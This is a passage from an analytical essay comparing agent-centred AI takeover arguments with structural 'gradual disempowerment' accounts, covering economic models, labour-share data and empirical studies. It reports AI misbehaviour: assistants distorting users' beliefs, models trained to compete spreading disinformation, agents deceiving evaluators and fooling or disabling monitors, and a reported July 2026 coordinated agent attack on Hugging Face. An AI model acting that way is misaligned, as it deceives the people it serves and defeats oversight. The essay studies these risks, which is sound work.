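A larger gap has a much larger effect. A group that reinvests half of its income would keep only about 1% of its original share after the same 10,000-fold growth, but it would be about a hundred times richer than when it started. In Kulveit and colleagues' terms, this is severe relative disempowerment without any absolute disempowerment, as long as land and energy don't become too expensive.

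The model also assumes that owners keep what they own. Christiano thought that taxes already move far more wealth from high savers to low savers than a savings gap like the one in his example would, and that expropriation in war moves it faster still. If competition between thrifty and less thrifty groups killed people, he expected it would do so through war or through a race into space in which nobody's property was secure.

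Differences in saving are only one reason a group that looks after people might grow more slowly. It may also need time for meetings, or refuse profitable deals that would harm someone. If its total disadvantage in annual growth is d, its wealth relative to a rival's halves every ln 2/d years. That is about 690 years if d is 0.1 percentage points, 69 years if d is 1 point, and 7 years if d is 10 points.

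In the savings model, the disadvantage d equals the return r times the gap in saving rates, S − s. A four-point gap at a 5% return gives a disadvantage of 0.2 points, and the relative decline takes about 350 years to reach a half. If AI sped up economic growth so much that the return was 100% a year, the same gap would give a disadvantage of 4 points, and the decline would take about 17 years. Christiano's measure counts growth rather than years, so a process that is slow on that measure could still be quick in calendar time.

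Christiano and Critch could both accept this arithmetic and still disagree, because they differ about the size of d. Christiano thought preserving human values would be an extremely small burden unless alignment turned out to be hard. Critch thought coordination would add a large burden. He described the ruthless group's advantages as too small to provoke regulators but substantial once they had accumulated for long enough.

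That description creates a difficulty for Critch's story. Governments might well miss a 1-point disadvantage in any single year, but they would have decades to notice the trend and tax the faster group. A 10-point disadvantage would leave them only a few years, but it would be hard to miss. His story works best if d is small and governments stay inattentive for a long time, or if d is large and governments can't agree even though they know what is happening.

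Assuming that every AI is faithful also changes d. An owner who has to supervise her system closely is at a disadvantage against a rival who doesn't bother, but if she can trust the system, she can let it run at full speed and decide later what to do with the profits. Most of the disadvantage that Critch described came from the board's meetings, and a faithful system makes most of those meetings unnecessary.

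One defender of the gradual disempowerment argument later pointed out that even if a system was aligned, its owners would need strong evidence of this before trusting it, and that getting the evidence might take enormous resources. Someone willing to skip the checks would then overtake someone who insisted on them.

### Gradual disempowerment without misaligned AI

Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not rely on firms with opaque objectives, so removing the misaligned agent should weaken it less. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* still objects to each of the argument's three parts, which cover the economy, culture and the state.

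The economic objection is that all income has to go to somebody. If AI systems earn no wages, everything goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, anyone can make more copies of them until wages only just cover their running costs, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could also tax their earnings at more than 50% and give the money to people. A defender replied that similar reasoning would prove that companies can never grow, because competition pushes revenue down towards costs, yet some companies earn a surplus and use it to build lasting advantages.

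The reply shows that AI systems could accumulate wealth if they were allowed to keep it. But a faithful system would hand its surplus to its owner. For AI systems to become rich themselves, people would have to grant them property, or the systems would have to take it against their owners' wishes. So without misalignment, the economic argument mostly predicts very unequal ownership among people.

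On culture, the critic accepts that AI may produce most of what people read and watch, but expects people with money to keep choosing what succeeds. On the state, the critic asks how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies would lose their power if each could consult a truthful superintelligent adviser. Only a few dozen people hold such power, and they deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. The critic guesses that a future in which all humans lose power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

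The objections about the state give reason to think that the few dozen people at the top would keep their influence, but little reason to think that anybody else would. The critic finds the argument much more convincing as an explanation of how most people could lose their influence while owners and officials kept theirs. Nobody would need to plan a coup, because the elite would only have to let markets, competition and cultural change continue after ordinary people's labour had lost its value. This is a structural account, and it still holds without a misaligned agent.

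Whether it also describes an existential catastrophe depends on how one understands humanity's potential. One commenter argued that a billionaire who killed nearly everyone except his followers would technically leave that potential intact, since some people would still be alive and in control. Another found this disgusting and thought it would terribly impoverish human diversity and values. Bostrom's example of a permanent repressive world government supports the second commenter, since its rulers could also be human. On that view, permanent rule by a few owners could be an existential catastrophe, particularly if they couldn't be removed and didn't care about anyone else.

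In a long exchange with Kulveit and others, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research argued against the claim that everyone would be disempowered. He thought shareholders, directors and politicians would refuse to hand an organisation to an AI that ignored them. They wouldn't need to coordinate, because each would want to keep their own power. He accepted that competition could lead to power grabs, biological weapons and environmental ruin, and even thought it fairly plausible that more than half of humanity would die in conflicts during a period of very rapid progress. But of the outcomes he listed, he thought only power-seeking by misaligned AI was very likely to disempower everyone.

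One of his opponents offered a simple model. Teams A and B each consist of people and AI systems, and whichever has more power at the end of the week survives. The people in A ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible, while the people in B add the condition that they stay in charge. The opponent predicted that A would win but its people would lose control.

Greenblatt questioned the rules, since both teams might survive. He also questioned how much of a disadvantage B's condition creates. If B's AI is faithful, it can seek power exactly as A's does, set aside a tiny fraction of its resources to keep B's people alive, and let them decide later how to use the rest. With almost no disadvantage, B should win about half the time, so the model's result again depends on d.

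Greenblatt then considered the case in which alignment isn't solved. Suppose B starts anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, with every lead equally likely. B spends one extra month on safety, which gives it a 50% chance of making its AI faithful. It then finishes first in 2/6 of cases and finishes first with a faithful AI in 1/6, a third of its original one-half chance. The loss is large because the race has a single winner. If both teams survived in an economy that doubled every year, a one-month delay would cause only a one-time loss of about 6% of B's relative position.

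Much of the 2025 dispute depends on the difference between a single delay and a permanent drag on growth. Greenblatt expected one delay to be enough, since faithful systems could then help to keep their successors faithful. His opponent expected owners to be tempted repeatedly to risk misalignment in order to compete. In the opponent's example, a faithful AI tells its owner that it can build a successor that will beat the competition but has only a 90% chance of being aligned, and the owner agrees. If owners accept the same gamble ten times, the chance that every successor is aligned is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The example is a good argument for worrying about competition but a poor one for a catastrophe without misaligned AI, because the owners' decisions eventually produce a misaligned agent.

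### A faithful AI for every person

Some readers thought a strong enough form of alignment would solve the whole problem. One of them relied on corrigibility, which usually means an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. This reader meant something more demanding, a system that behaves like an extension of its user. The reader compared such a system to prosthetic legs, and an ordinary assistant to being carried by someone else. The reader argued that people with such systems would become more capable themselves, so machines wouldn't leave them behind, but admitted that the idea was still conceptual.

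Kulveit's co-author Duvenaud replied that even fully aligned personal representatives wouldn't necessarily solve important collective action problems in people's favour. He wasn't certain, and said it depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. If several small states in an arms race all had superintelligent diplomats, the diplomats might negotiate a treaty. Or they might compete to make threats they couldn't withdraw, and the weaker states might refuse to share power for fear of being outmanoeuvred later.

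He also compared people to monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a city, with human representatives who sincerely argue for them. Other humans care only about growth and security. The representatives can't create wealth as quickly as people with no monkeys to look after, so they become a small, weak constituency. Companies bid for the land, governments tax it, and even the monkeys who own shares eventually have to sell and go broke paying rent.

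This argument is structural, since no representative betrays the monkeys, but it is also about d. The monkeys lose because helping them slows their representatives down, and because the city drives up the price of land faster than the monkeys' shares gain value. If the monkeys owned half the city and the courts protected their title, they could pay the rent indefinitely. The analogy also assumes that some of the humans have no loyalty to any monkey. For people and AI, this would mean systems whose principals don't care about everyone else, or systems with no principal at all.

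Duvenaud conceded that gradual disempowerment is perhaps a subset or an extension of the alignment problem, because agents aligned to a person or an organisation would at some point start working on it for their principals.

### Who the principal is

Kulveit's own reply to Greenblatt was different, and it is the best defence of the claim that alignment isn't enough. He pointed out that companies, ministries and armies, rather than individual people, develop or deploy most AI systems, and he thinks these institutions are much less closely tied to people's interests than they appear. People may therefore lose power because AI systems serve these institutions faithfully.

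Greenblatt assumed that a few humans are in charge of every institution and will protect themselves. Kulveit doubted that leaders have that much control. In his experience, powerful people mostly serve the logic of the institutions they lead, while avoiding flagrant harm to the citizens or shareholders they nominally work for and pursuing some of their own interests. A chief executive gets money and status for helping the company grow, and one who put something else first might lose the job to someone who didn't.

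Honest advice might not help either. In Kulveit's example, a citizen asks a wise and harmless AI whether people are losing control. It says yes, and that avoiding this will take a massive reform of the government. But it can't advise anyone on how to destabilise the government, because that would be illegal and government-aligned overseers are monitoring it, so it offers some mental health advice instead. The AI tells the truth but still can't do what the citizen wants, because she isn't its only principal.

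Greenblatt agreed that people would be in trouble if somebody literally aligned every AI to the mission of a non-profit organisation, but he argued that people with power wouldn't do it because they would lose their own positions. He also relied on the official purpose of companies, which is to benefit their shareholders. A commenter in the 2021 exchange had already questioned this, arguing that managers try to maximise the share price, which isn't the same as benefiting shareholders.

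Suppose a million savers own shares in the mining company through a pension fund, and an AI votes their shares to raise the value of the portfolio, as the fund's mandate requires. Another AI runs the company and does what the shareholders vote for. The company pollutes the savers' drinking water because this is profitable, and both systems have done their jobs. Greenblatt's argument holds only if the savers notice and change the mandate. Kulveit's holds only if they can't, because the chain of institutions is too long or they have too little leverage. Large funds already vote on behalf of savers who rarely know how the funds vote, so part of this chain exists, but those savers can still move their money and vote for stricter pollution laws.

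Kulveit's reply therefore shows that aligning an AI with its principal's intent isn't enough, since the principal may be a body that doesn't serve people. It doesn't show that such bodies would keep escaping human control once their owners had excellent advice, and it doesn't estimate how likely that is.

### Three ways the agent returns

An account can appear to leave out the misaligned agent and still depend on something that behaves like one.

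The Production Web still includes a subtly misaligned AI, which enters through the firms' opaque objectives. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a milder version in its most favourable reconstruction of gradual disempowerment. The AI systems in that reconstruction don't try to seize power, but they flatter their users, play down long-term risks and spend some resources on goals of their own. Competition rewards the people who tolerate this.

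Such systems meet the definition of a misaligned agent if they pursue goals that their principals would reject. But they needn't satisfy Carlsmith's later premises, because they never seek power on a large scale. The critic considers this scenario distinct and worth some thought, but doubts that it would last, because millions of fast AI researchers would be working on alignment while it unfolded. They would keep improving if they were honest enough to make progress, and if they were dishonest enough to sabotage the work, the danger would be an ordinary takeover. A co-author of Kulveit et al. accepted that the paper says little about how gradual disempowerment relates to takeover, and said that a large part of the reason for studying it is that it makes takeover more likely.

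The test should remove only misaligned AI systems. If processes also count as agents, an optional reading that *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* advises against, then removing every misaligned agent also removes destructive competition, and every structural account automatically fails the premise test. Kulveit's description of institutions as "superagents" could lead to the same problem. It may be a useful way to describe a ministry, but making an AI system obey its owner does not change the ministry.

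One version would be more than a change of wording, because it would involve a real new agent. Christiano raised the possibility that many AI systems might jointly start planning for production even though none of them values it for its own sake. But he noted that Critch hadn't described what such an agent would be like or how it would come about.

Finally, the misaligned agent can be the institution that the AI serves. The pension fund's AI does what the fund wants, but the fund wants something that harms the savers. Critch's A′ group is a human counterpart, with obedient systems and users who don't care about everyone else. In both cases, nothing is wrong with any AI system, and aligning the systems better to the institution or the group would make things worse. Of the three possibilities, only this one keeps the assumption that the AI is faithful and still explains why people lose control.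 It also depends on empirical claims about firms and governments that the agent-centred argument doesn't need.

Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis passes this test more easily than any of these, because the criminals and repressive governments in her scenario want the harm their systems do. If everyone had a faithful AI, potential victims would be better defended, so the scenario would be less likely but still possible.

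| Account | Owners are content with what they see | AI serves the people in charge and tells them the truth | AI serves an institution's aims | Everyone has a faithful AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-centred argument | Survives | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Production Web | Survives | Mostly fails, unless looking after people slows growth a lot | Survives if firms' aims no longer include their owners' welfare | Survives only as a failure to bargain |
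| Flash War | Survives | Survives, but good forecasts make it less likely | Survives | Survives, but less likely |
| Gradual disempowerment | Survives | Survives for most people, while a few keep power | Survives in its strongest form | Uncertain, and depends on whether smarter parties cooperate better |
| Accumulative hypothesis | Survives | Survives through misuse | Survives | Survives, but less likely |

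## Measurements and experiments that bear on the structural accounts

After the first test, much still depends on d, the yearly growth that a group gives up by looking after people. Christiano and Critch based their arguments about d only on invented examples. Researchers and statistical agencies have since measured workers' share of the economy's income, how readily people hand decisions to AI, and how competition affects AI systems, but none of them has measured d.

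Their results do bear on a claim that both Critch and Kulveit and colleagues need, which is that people who resist competitive pressure lose out to people who don't. For this to be true, competition has to reward automating or cutting corners, the reward has to be large enough to change who wins, and the advantage has to build up until cautious people are too weak to matter. A study can strongly support the first condition without testing the other two.

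### Workers' share of American income

Kulveit and colleagues wrote that about 60% of US GDP goes to workers. The latest official figures are lower. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that workers received 52.9% of the output of American businesses outside farming in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The agency soon revised the figure to 52.8% in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*.

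In November it put the third quarter at 53.0%, which The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) also described as the lowest on record. Both records can be right only if the agency had revised the second quarter upwards in between. A single record low means little, because revisions can be about as large as the change from one quarter to the next.

The Commerce Department uses a different measure. It found that in the third quarter, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total of all income earned in the country. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), this puts 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of that income.

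Much of the gap between 60% and either figure could come from differences in coverage and in the treatment of self-employed people, so it does not show that workers have lost ten points since Kulveit and colleagues wrote. The Bureau of Labor Statistics figure covers only about 76% of GDP, because it leaves out farms, government, non-profit organisations and households. It includes an estimate for self-employed people, which assumes that they earn as much per hour as employees. The Commerce Department figure covers the whole economy but counts only employees.

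Following one series over time is a fairer comparison. UA.News' *Labor's share of US economic output falls to record 52.8%*, a summary of an article in *Fortune*, gives an average of about 55.6% for this decade, so the second quarter's 52.8% was nearly three points below average. If AI caused the whole drop, it would correspond to about one machine for every nineteen workers in the simple wage model from the discussion of gradual disempowerment, far fewer than the nine machines per worker in the earlier example.

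AI probably didn't cause the whole drop in the labour share, and the agency's tables suggest another explanation. The labour share is the labour cost of a unit of output divided by its price. For all businesses, including farms, labour cost per unit rose 1.4% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while prices rose 4.7%. That alone lowers the labour share by about 3% of its value, or between one and two percentage points. Payments other than wages, such as profits, rent and interest, rose 8.6% per unit. Firms can produce these numbers by raising prices faster than pay, without replacing any workers.

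If machines were taking over jobs on a large scale, hours worked should fall and output per hour should grow unusually fast. Outside farming, hours rose by 0.2% over the year and output per hour grew by 2.2%, close to its average of 2.1% a year since 1947.

There is some tentative evidence the other way. Output per hour has grown faster since 2019 than in the previous business cycle, when it grew 1.5% a year. In the third quarter of 2026, output rose at an annual rate of 3.7% while hours worked barely changed. Raymond Robertson, a Texas A&M University economist quoted by UA.News, thinks automation is displacing some workers. But quarterly productivity growth is erratic. The annual rate was 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025 and 0.8% two quarters later, so it would take several years of rapid growth to make Robertson's explanation convincing.

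The labour share also can't show who gained the influence that workers lost. For now, the rest of the income goes mostly to human owners, which looks more like the growing inequality that critics of gradual disempowerment predicted than a loss of influence for humanity as a whole.

Duvenaud doubts that owners are safe either. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded in August 2025, he gave the example of the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. They owned the land and had the political connections, yet they mostly missed out on the new industrial wealth. As he understands it, they became slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country became much richer. But the industrialists who overtook them were also people, so the example is better evidence that one group of owners can lose its position than that everyone can.

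The labour share is very weak evidence that those who resist lose out, because it is an average over firms. Among firms that kept their staff, some may have lost their customers while others thrived. Only a comparison between these two kinds of firm would bear on d.

### Handing decisions to an assistant

*Who's in Charge?* is about a much smaller loss of control, in which one person gives up their judgement to an AI assistant during one conversation. Two of its four authors, Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, also wrote the gradual disempowerment argument. The other two work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, the assistant in the study.

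The paper calls people situationally disempowered to the extent that they have false beliefs about their situation, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. For example, a resident might be deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might push her into ranking jobs above wildlife when that isn't her own view. Or she might be short of time and send the council a comment the assistant drafted that doesn't express what she thinks.

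Nobody can determine a user's true values from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. A tool let them analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025 without reading them. A small Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one graded the rest from "none" to "severe".

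Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. The other two kinds each appeared in between 0.01% and 0.1%. By the paper's calculation, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases of reality distortion a day at this rate.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of all use.

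The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In another 0.018%, users had typically sent messages that Claude wrote and then regretted it. The paper describes these figures as lower bounds, because people who regret following advice often don't return to the same conversation to mention it.

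The rates are so low that even a few grading errors could distort them. The larger model came within one grade of human raters more than 95% of the time, which is a lenient standard on a four-grade scale. If it wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. The researchers warn against treating the results as precise.

In these conversations, the user typically proposed something, Claude agreed emphatically, and the user built on the answer. Users seldom pushed back, and in most cases the assistant hadn't set out to mislead anyone. This fits Kulveit and colleagues' expectation that people will give up influence willingly, one convenient step at a time.

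The researchers graded more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The proportion with at least moderate potential rose, particularly from about June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain the increase.

Part of the rise may still come from changes in which conversations get rated. People who click a rating button aren't typical users, and the mix of people who do may have changed. As models improve, fewer people have a reason to complain about a wrong answer, so personal conversations make up more of the remaining ratings. The paper also suggests that users may have become more comfortable talking about their troubles. It doesn't attribute the rise to any one cause.

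The study's user ratings are its most relevant evidence on competition. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with all three kinds of disempowerment potential. Ratings were much lower where users had acted on Claude's advice or judgements and come to regret it, but they were above average where users had adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. An assistant that encouraged people to use their own judgement might therefore please them less, and its maker might lose customers.

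Anthropic's training doesn't seem to have passed this pressure on in full. The researchers tested a preference model, which scores answers during training in place of human raters. They generated 360 prompts that would tempt an assistant to take over a decision, sampled 32 answers to each, and had the preference model pick the best. This selection left the rate of disempowering answers about the same, so the model neither discouraged them nor favoured them much.

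So one company has a commercial incentive that it hasn't fully acted on. The study can't show how much the company would lose by resisting it completely, because users rated whole conversations and never saw a more restrained answer for comparison.

The paper's kind of disempowerment also differs from the kind that Kulveit and colleagues fear. The paper allows that even a prisoner can be situationally empowered, if she understands her position and acts on her own values. In a world of gradual disempowerment, well-informed citizens might do the same and achieve nothing, because no institution needs them. Conversely, someone who lets Claude write all her love letters may still have a job and a vote. A rise in either kind might help cause the other, but measuring one does not measure the other.

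### Training models to win an audience

The claim that competition makes AI systems behave worse is easier to test by experiment. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over customers, voters and social media users. The title refers to Alexander's essay on multipolar traps.

El and Zou used two small open models, Qwen and Llama, each with about eight billion parameters. For every product, candidate or news story, a model wrote competing messages, and a simulated audience of 20 characters, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. One training method used only the winning messages, while the other also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. They then tested the trained models on 1,024 new items for each task and used GPT-4o to flag harmful messages.

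The results for the second method, with gains beside harms, were:

| Task | Model | Contests won against its untrained version | Harm | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misleading product claims | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misleading product claims | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| | | | Populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% |
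| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| | | | Populist rhetoric | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| | | | Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| | | | Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Harm increased in nine of these ten comparisons, although the prompts told the models to stay truthful. That makes the experiment an awkward example for a structural account, which concerns harm from models that follow their instructions. In one sales pitch, a model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description never mentioned. In a post about a bombing, a model changed "at least 78" deaths to 80.

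The abstract makes the effect sound larger and tidier than it was. It sets a 6.3% increase in sales beside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 6.3% means that the trained model won 56.3% of its contests, when an even match would give 50%, so it isn't an increase in sales. The 14.0% is the relative rise from 2.28% to 2.60%, or from about 23 misleading pitches in 1,024 to about 27. The rise in Qwen's disinformation on social media, from about 17 posts to 49, is a much firmer result.

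The results also put a rough limit on how many contests a seller would lose by staying honest. Suppose a seller trains Llama in the same way but discards every pitch that GPT-4o flags, and loses all of those contests. The seller would still win at least 53.3% of contests, because only 2.6% of pitches were flagged. For Qwen on social media, discarding both kinds of harmful post would leave a win rate of at least 50.9%. In these two cases, a competitor who trained honestly would win only slightly less often than one who trained without scruples. A competitor who refused to train at all would lose more, so the experiment is better evidence of pressure to adopt the technology than of pressure to lie with it.

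The limit isn't useful for populist rhetoric, which appeared in at least a quarter of the campaign statements. A candidate who gave it up might lose many votes or none. GPT-4o may also miss subtler deception. For example, one pitch praised the watch case's "high-quality materials", which isn't strictly false but might mislead a customer.

In one case, Qwen learned only from winning sales pitches, and its misleading claims rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. It gained almost nothing, winning just 50.1% of contests. Training a model to win can apparently cause harm that doesn't help it win. Competition wouldn't favour such a model over an honest one, although a careless company might still release it.

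El and Zou checked one result on people. They showed participants pairs of product descriptions, one from the trained Llama and one from the original, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), very close to the simulated result. The check covered one model on one task, and participants spent no money. It tested only whether the descriptions were persuasive, so it doesn't confirm that real customers would reward deception.

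Whether a 56% win rate drives a seller out of business depends on whether each year's earnings affect the next year's sales. If customers choose afresh each year and split 56 to 44, the losing seller keeps 44% of the market indefinitely. If sellers instead grow from what they earned the year before, so that the ratio between their market shares increases by a factor of 56/44 each year, the losing seller has about 8% after ten years. Critch's argument requires this kind of compounding. El and Zou's contests cover only a single period, so they don't test whether it occurs.

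### From these measures to a permanent loss

Duvenaud told Wiblin about several emerging projects, including a Gradual Disempowerment Index, an effort to work out how to measure the agency that people are losing and then track it over time. He said the research was in its "beta" stage, and as he described it, the index had no measurements yet.

Even with good data, the index would be hard to build. Suppose it averaged scores from 0 to 1 for people's influence in four areas (work, politics, culture and armed force). If the work score fell to 0.1 while the other three stayed at 0.8, the index would be about 0.63, which doesn't seem alarming. Yet Kulveit and colleagues argue that people's political influence depends on institutions needing their work, so the other scores might be about to fall. The index would have to measure how the areas affect one another, and nobody has good estimates of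 that.

Duvenaud also thinks there might be a long, comfortable stage of relative disempowerment before land or power becomes scarce. On this view, rising living standards wouldn't count against the argument, which makes it harder to refute.

The forecast implies two stages that one could look for. In the first, workers' share of income would fall while real incomes rose. In the second, rent, food and energy would take a growing share of those incomes. Recent American figures fit the first stage only loosely. The labour share is at a record low, but real hourly pay fell by 0.1% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and rose by only 1.0% in the year to the third, according to The Tribune.

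Duvenaud predicts that politicians of every party will promise to protect jobs and keep humans in charge, and that competitive pressure will prevent them from keeping those promises. Researchers could test this more directly by listing such promises, counting how many became law, and checking how many of those laws were still in force five years later. If most of the laws survived in countries whose economies kept up with the rest, that would be evidence against the claim that those who resist lose out.

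One could make a similar comparison among companies by following firms that kept human managers, or AI laboratories that delayed a model for safety reasons, to see whether they lost customers and staff to less cautious rivals. However, a laboratory that is able to pause may already be ahead, so its survival wouldn't show that others could do the same. A pause of a few weeks is also a single delay, whereas Critch's argument depends on slower growth year after year.

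Another project Duvenaud mentioned would test forecasters instead of the economy. Researchers would train a language model only on text from before some date, such as 1950, and check how well it predicted what happened afterwards. A model with a good record might help predict the effects of different policies today. But machines have never made most human labour worthless, so even an excellent record on the twentieth century would be limited support for a forecast about a world in which they had.

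Duvenaud estimates a 70–80% probability of "doom", the destruction of much of what humanity values, by 2100. No measurement comes close to supporting this estimate or ruling it out, because it depends on his arguments about what happens when people are no longer needed, and all existing measurements were made while people were still needed.

Permanence is even harder to measure, because any trend observed so far could later reverse. Some of the trends above already have, at least briefly. In the Claude ratings data, the rate of conversations with signs of actual harm rose in the summer of 2025 and fell again by the end of the year. To show that a loss of control is irreversible, researchers would have to find people who had the legal right to take a decision back from an AI system, a company or a ministry, but tried and failed. They would also have to show that later attempts with more people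 and better advice would fail too.

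## Second test: ask whether the two cases stand or fall on the same evidence

Existing measurements can't show how likely either kind of catastrophe is, but later ones might change our estimates. The evidence test is whether the same measurements would change the estimates for both.

### Six possible observations

The table shows how each of six observations should change the probability of catastrophe by each route. The structural column mainly covers gradual disempowerment, the account that relies least on AI having the wrong goals.

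| Observation | Agent-centred argument | Structural accounts |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems prove reliably intent-aligned | Lowers it a lot | Leaves them roughly alone, but lowers the Production Web |
| A developer catches a system deceiving it | Raises it | Leaves them alone |
| Workers' share of income falls steeply | Leaves it alone | Raises them |
| Workers' share of income holds up after broad automation | Leaves it alone | Lowers them |
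| Rival laboratories keep a joint slowdown | Lowers it | Lowers them |
| Citizens reverse an automation policy | Leaves it alone | Lowers them |

In five of the six rows, the evidence strengthens or weakens one argument but barely affects the other. This suggests two separate research programmes, although several of the marks are open to dispute.

A joint slowdown is the exception. If two rival laboratories agreed to slow down and both kept to it for years, Critch's claim that people won't agree to stop in time would look much weaker. The agent-centred argument would also be weaker, because the laboratories could spend the time testing and repairing their systems. But competition matters more to the structural accounts, since nothing would drive the Production Web without it. Cooperating laboratories would still face the agent-centred danger, only later, if nobody knew how to give a system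 the right objective.

A steep fall in the labour share could also slightly support the agent-centred argument, since both arguments assume that AI will become very capable. One reader made a similar point in the comments on Critch's post *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. The reader thought that any AI able to kill everyone within a decade after a loss of control would be so advanced that slow industrial decline would be a redundant cause. Critch agreed about extinctions that are complete within a decade, but expected the gradual route to account for later ones. News about the pace of AI progress therefore changes the estimates for both arguments and doesn't help to tell them apart.

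The labour share is weak evidence about the economic part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument until machines can do most jobs, and the recent American figures come from an economy in which people still do nearly all the work. If machines could do most of it more cheaply and people still earned half of all income, that part of the argument would be seriously weakened. A defender might reply that the law was forcing firms to employ people for show. But a law that could do that against the interests of every large firm would be a strong sign of human influence.

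Suppose a city lets software decide housing benefit claims until voters elect a council that brings back human caseworkers. This would count against the claim that lost influence is permanent, at least for one city and one kind of decision. It would do little to reassure anyone worried about the goals of a much more capable system.

### Caught deceiving, and the July 2026 incident

Developers have already made the observation in the table's deception row. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour, found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete the task or appear to have completed it. But according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), its researchers knew of no agent outside artificial scenarios that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. This supports Carlsmith's premise that systems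 with unintended behaviour are hard to avoid, but gives less support to the premises about seeking power.

Catching a system misbehaving is partly reassuring, because it shows that monitoring can work. METR found that the most advanced models reasoned in ordinary language on hard tasks, so people can probably monitor that reasoning. Companies' monitoring had caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but it varied in quality, and agents could fool it or switch it off. For the structural accounts, deception matters mainly through its effect on adoption, since a scandal might make firms slower to hand over decisions to AI.

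*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a large number of OpenAI's agents acted together to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both sides can cite this incident as evidence. The agent-centred side can point out that the AI systems did something that the people they worked for had not asked for and would have forbidden. The structural side can point to the number of agents involved and to the commercial pressure on companies to build and test such agents quickly.

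METR called for investigations that would cover both readings. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants to know what "motives" drove misbehaviour of this kind and how training and deployment produced them. If we answered one question, we would still have reason to ask the other. But the incident should raise the agent-centred estimate more, because gradual disempowerment is supposed to happen even with obedient AI systems, and these systems didn't obey. The number of agents makes little difference, since Carlsmith's argument already allows for many misaligned systems that cooperate.

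### What good news about alignment should do to the odds

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each route has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe and that the two are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. Researchers then find that AI systems are reliably intent-aligned, and this finding is five times likelier if the agent route isn't coming than if it is. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of the agent route:

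0.1 × 1 / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 5) = 2.2%

The structural route stays at 10%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is now 1 − 0.978 × 0.9, or 12%.

Someone who treated the two routes as a single hypothesis, "AI causes a catastrophe", would also start at 19%, but would apply the factor of five to all of it. This gives 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.81 × 5), or 4.5%, little more than a third of the correct figure. The 4.5% figure would be right only if the good news also cut the structural risk from 10% to about 2.4%.

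The factor of five is uncertain, because a system that hid its aims would pass many of the same tests as a faithful one. The finding might be only 1.5 times as likely if no catastrophe is coming by the agent route as if one is. The probability of catastrophe by that route would then fall only to 6.9%.

The assumption that the structural risk stays constant is also doubtful. A hospital that trusts its software will hand over more decisions, and sooner, than one that doesn't. But trustworthy systems could also warn people about where things are heading. In his 80,000 Hours interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud said that the two effects will work against each other and that it isn't at all clear which will be stronger in the long run.

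His example of the bad effect is clickbait. Viewers regret the time they spend on it and creators know what they are making, but a creator who switches to long educational videos loses viewers. If every creator had a faithful AI, the incentive would stay the same and the AI would help them make better clickbait. He also doubts that good advice is always enough, because people could see the First World War coming and their efforts to prevent it partly contributed to it.

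A more hopeful comment on *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* argues that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold most economic and political power. The obstacle is therefore probably getting them to agree on the danger and the remedy, and AI could help them agree on both sooner. The commenter usually worries that there won't be enough time to use such help, but a slide towards extinction over many years would leave plenty. The argument is much weaker if people lose influence but everyone survives, since powerful people may not oppose that.

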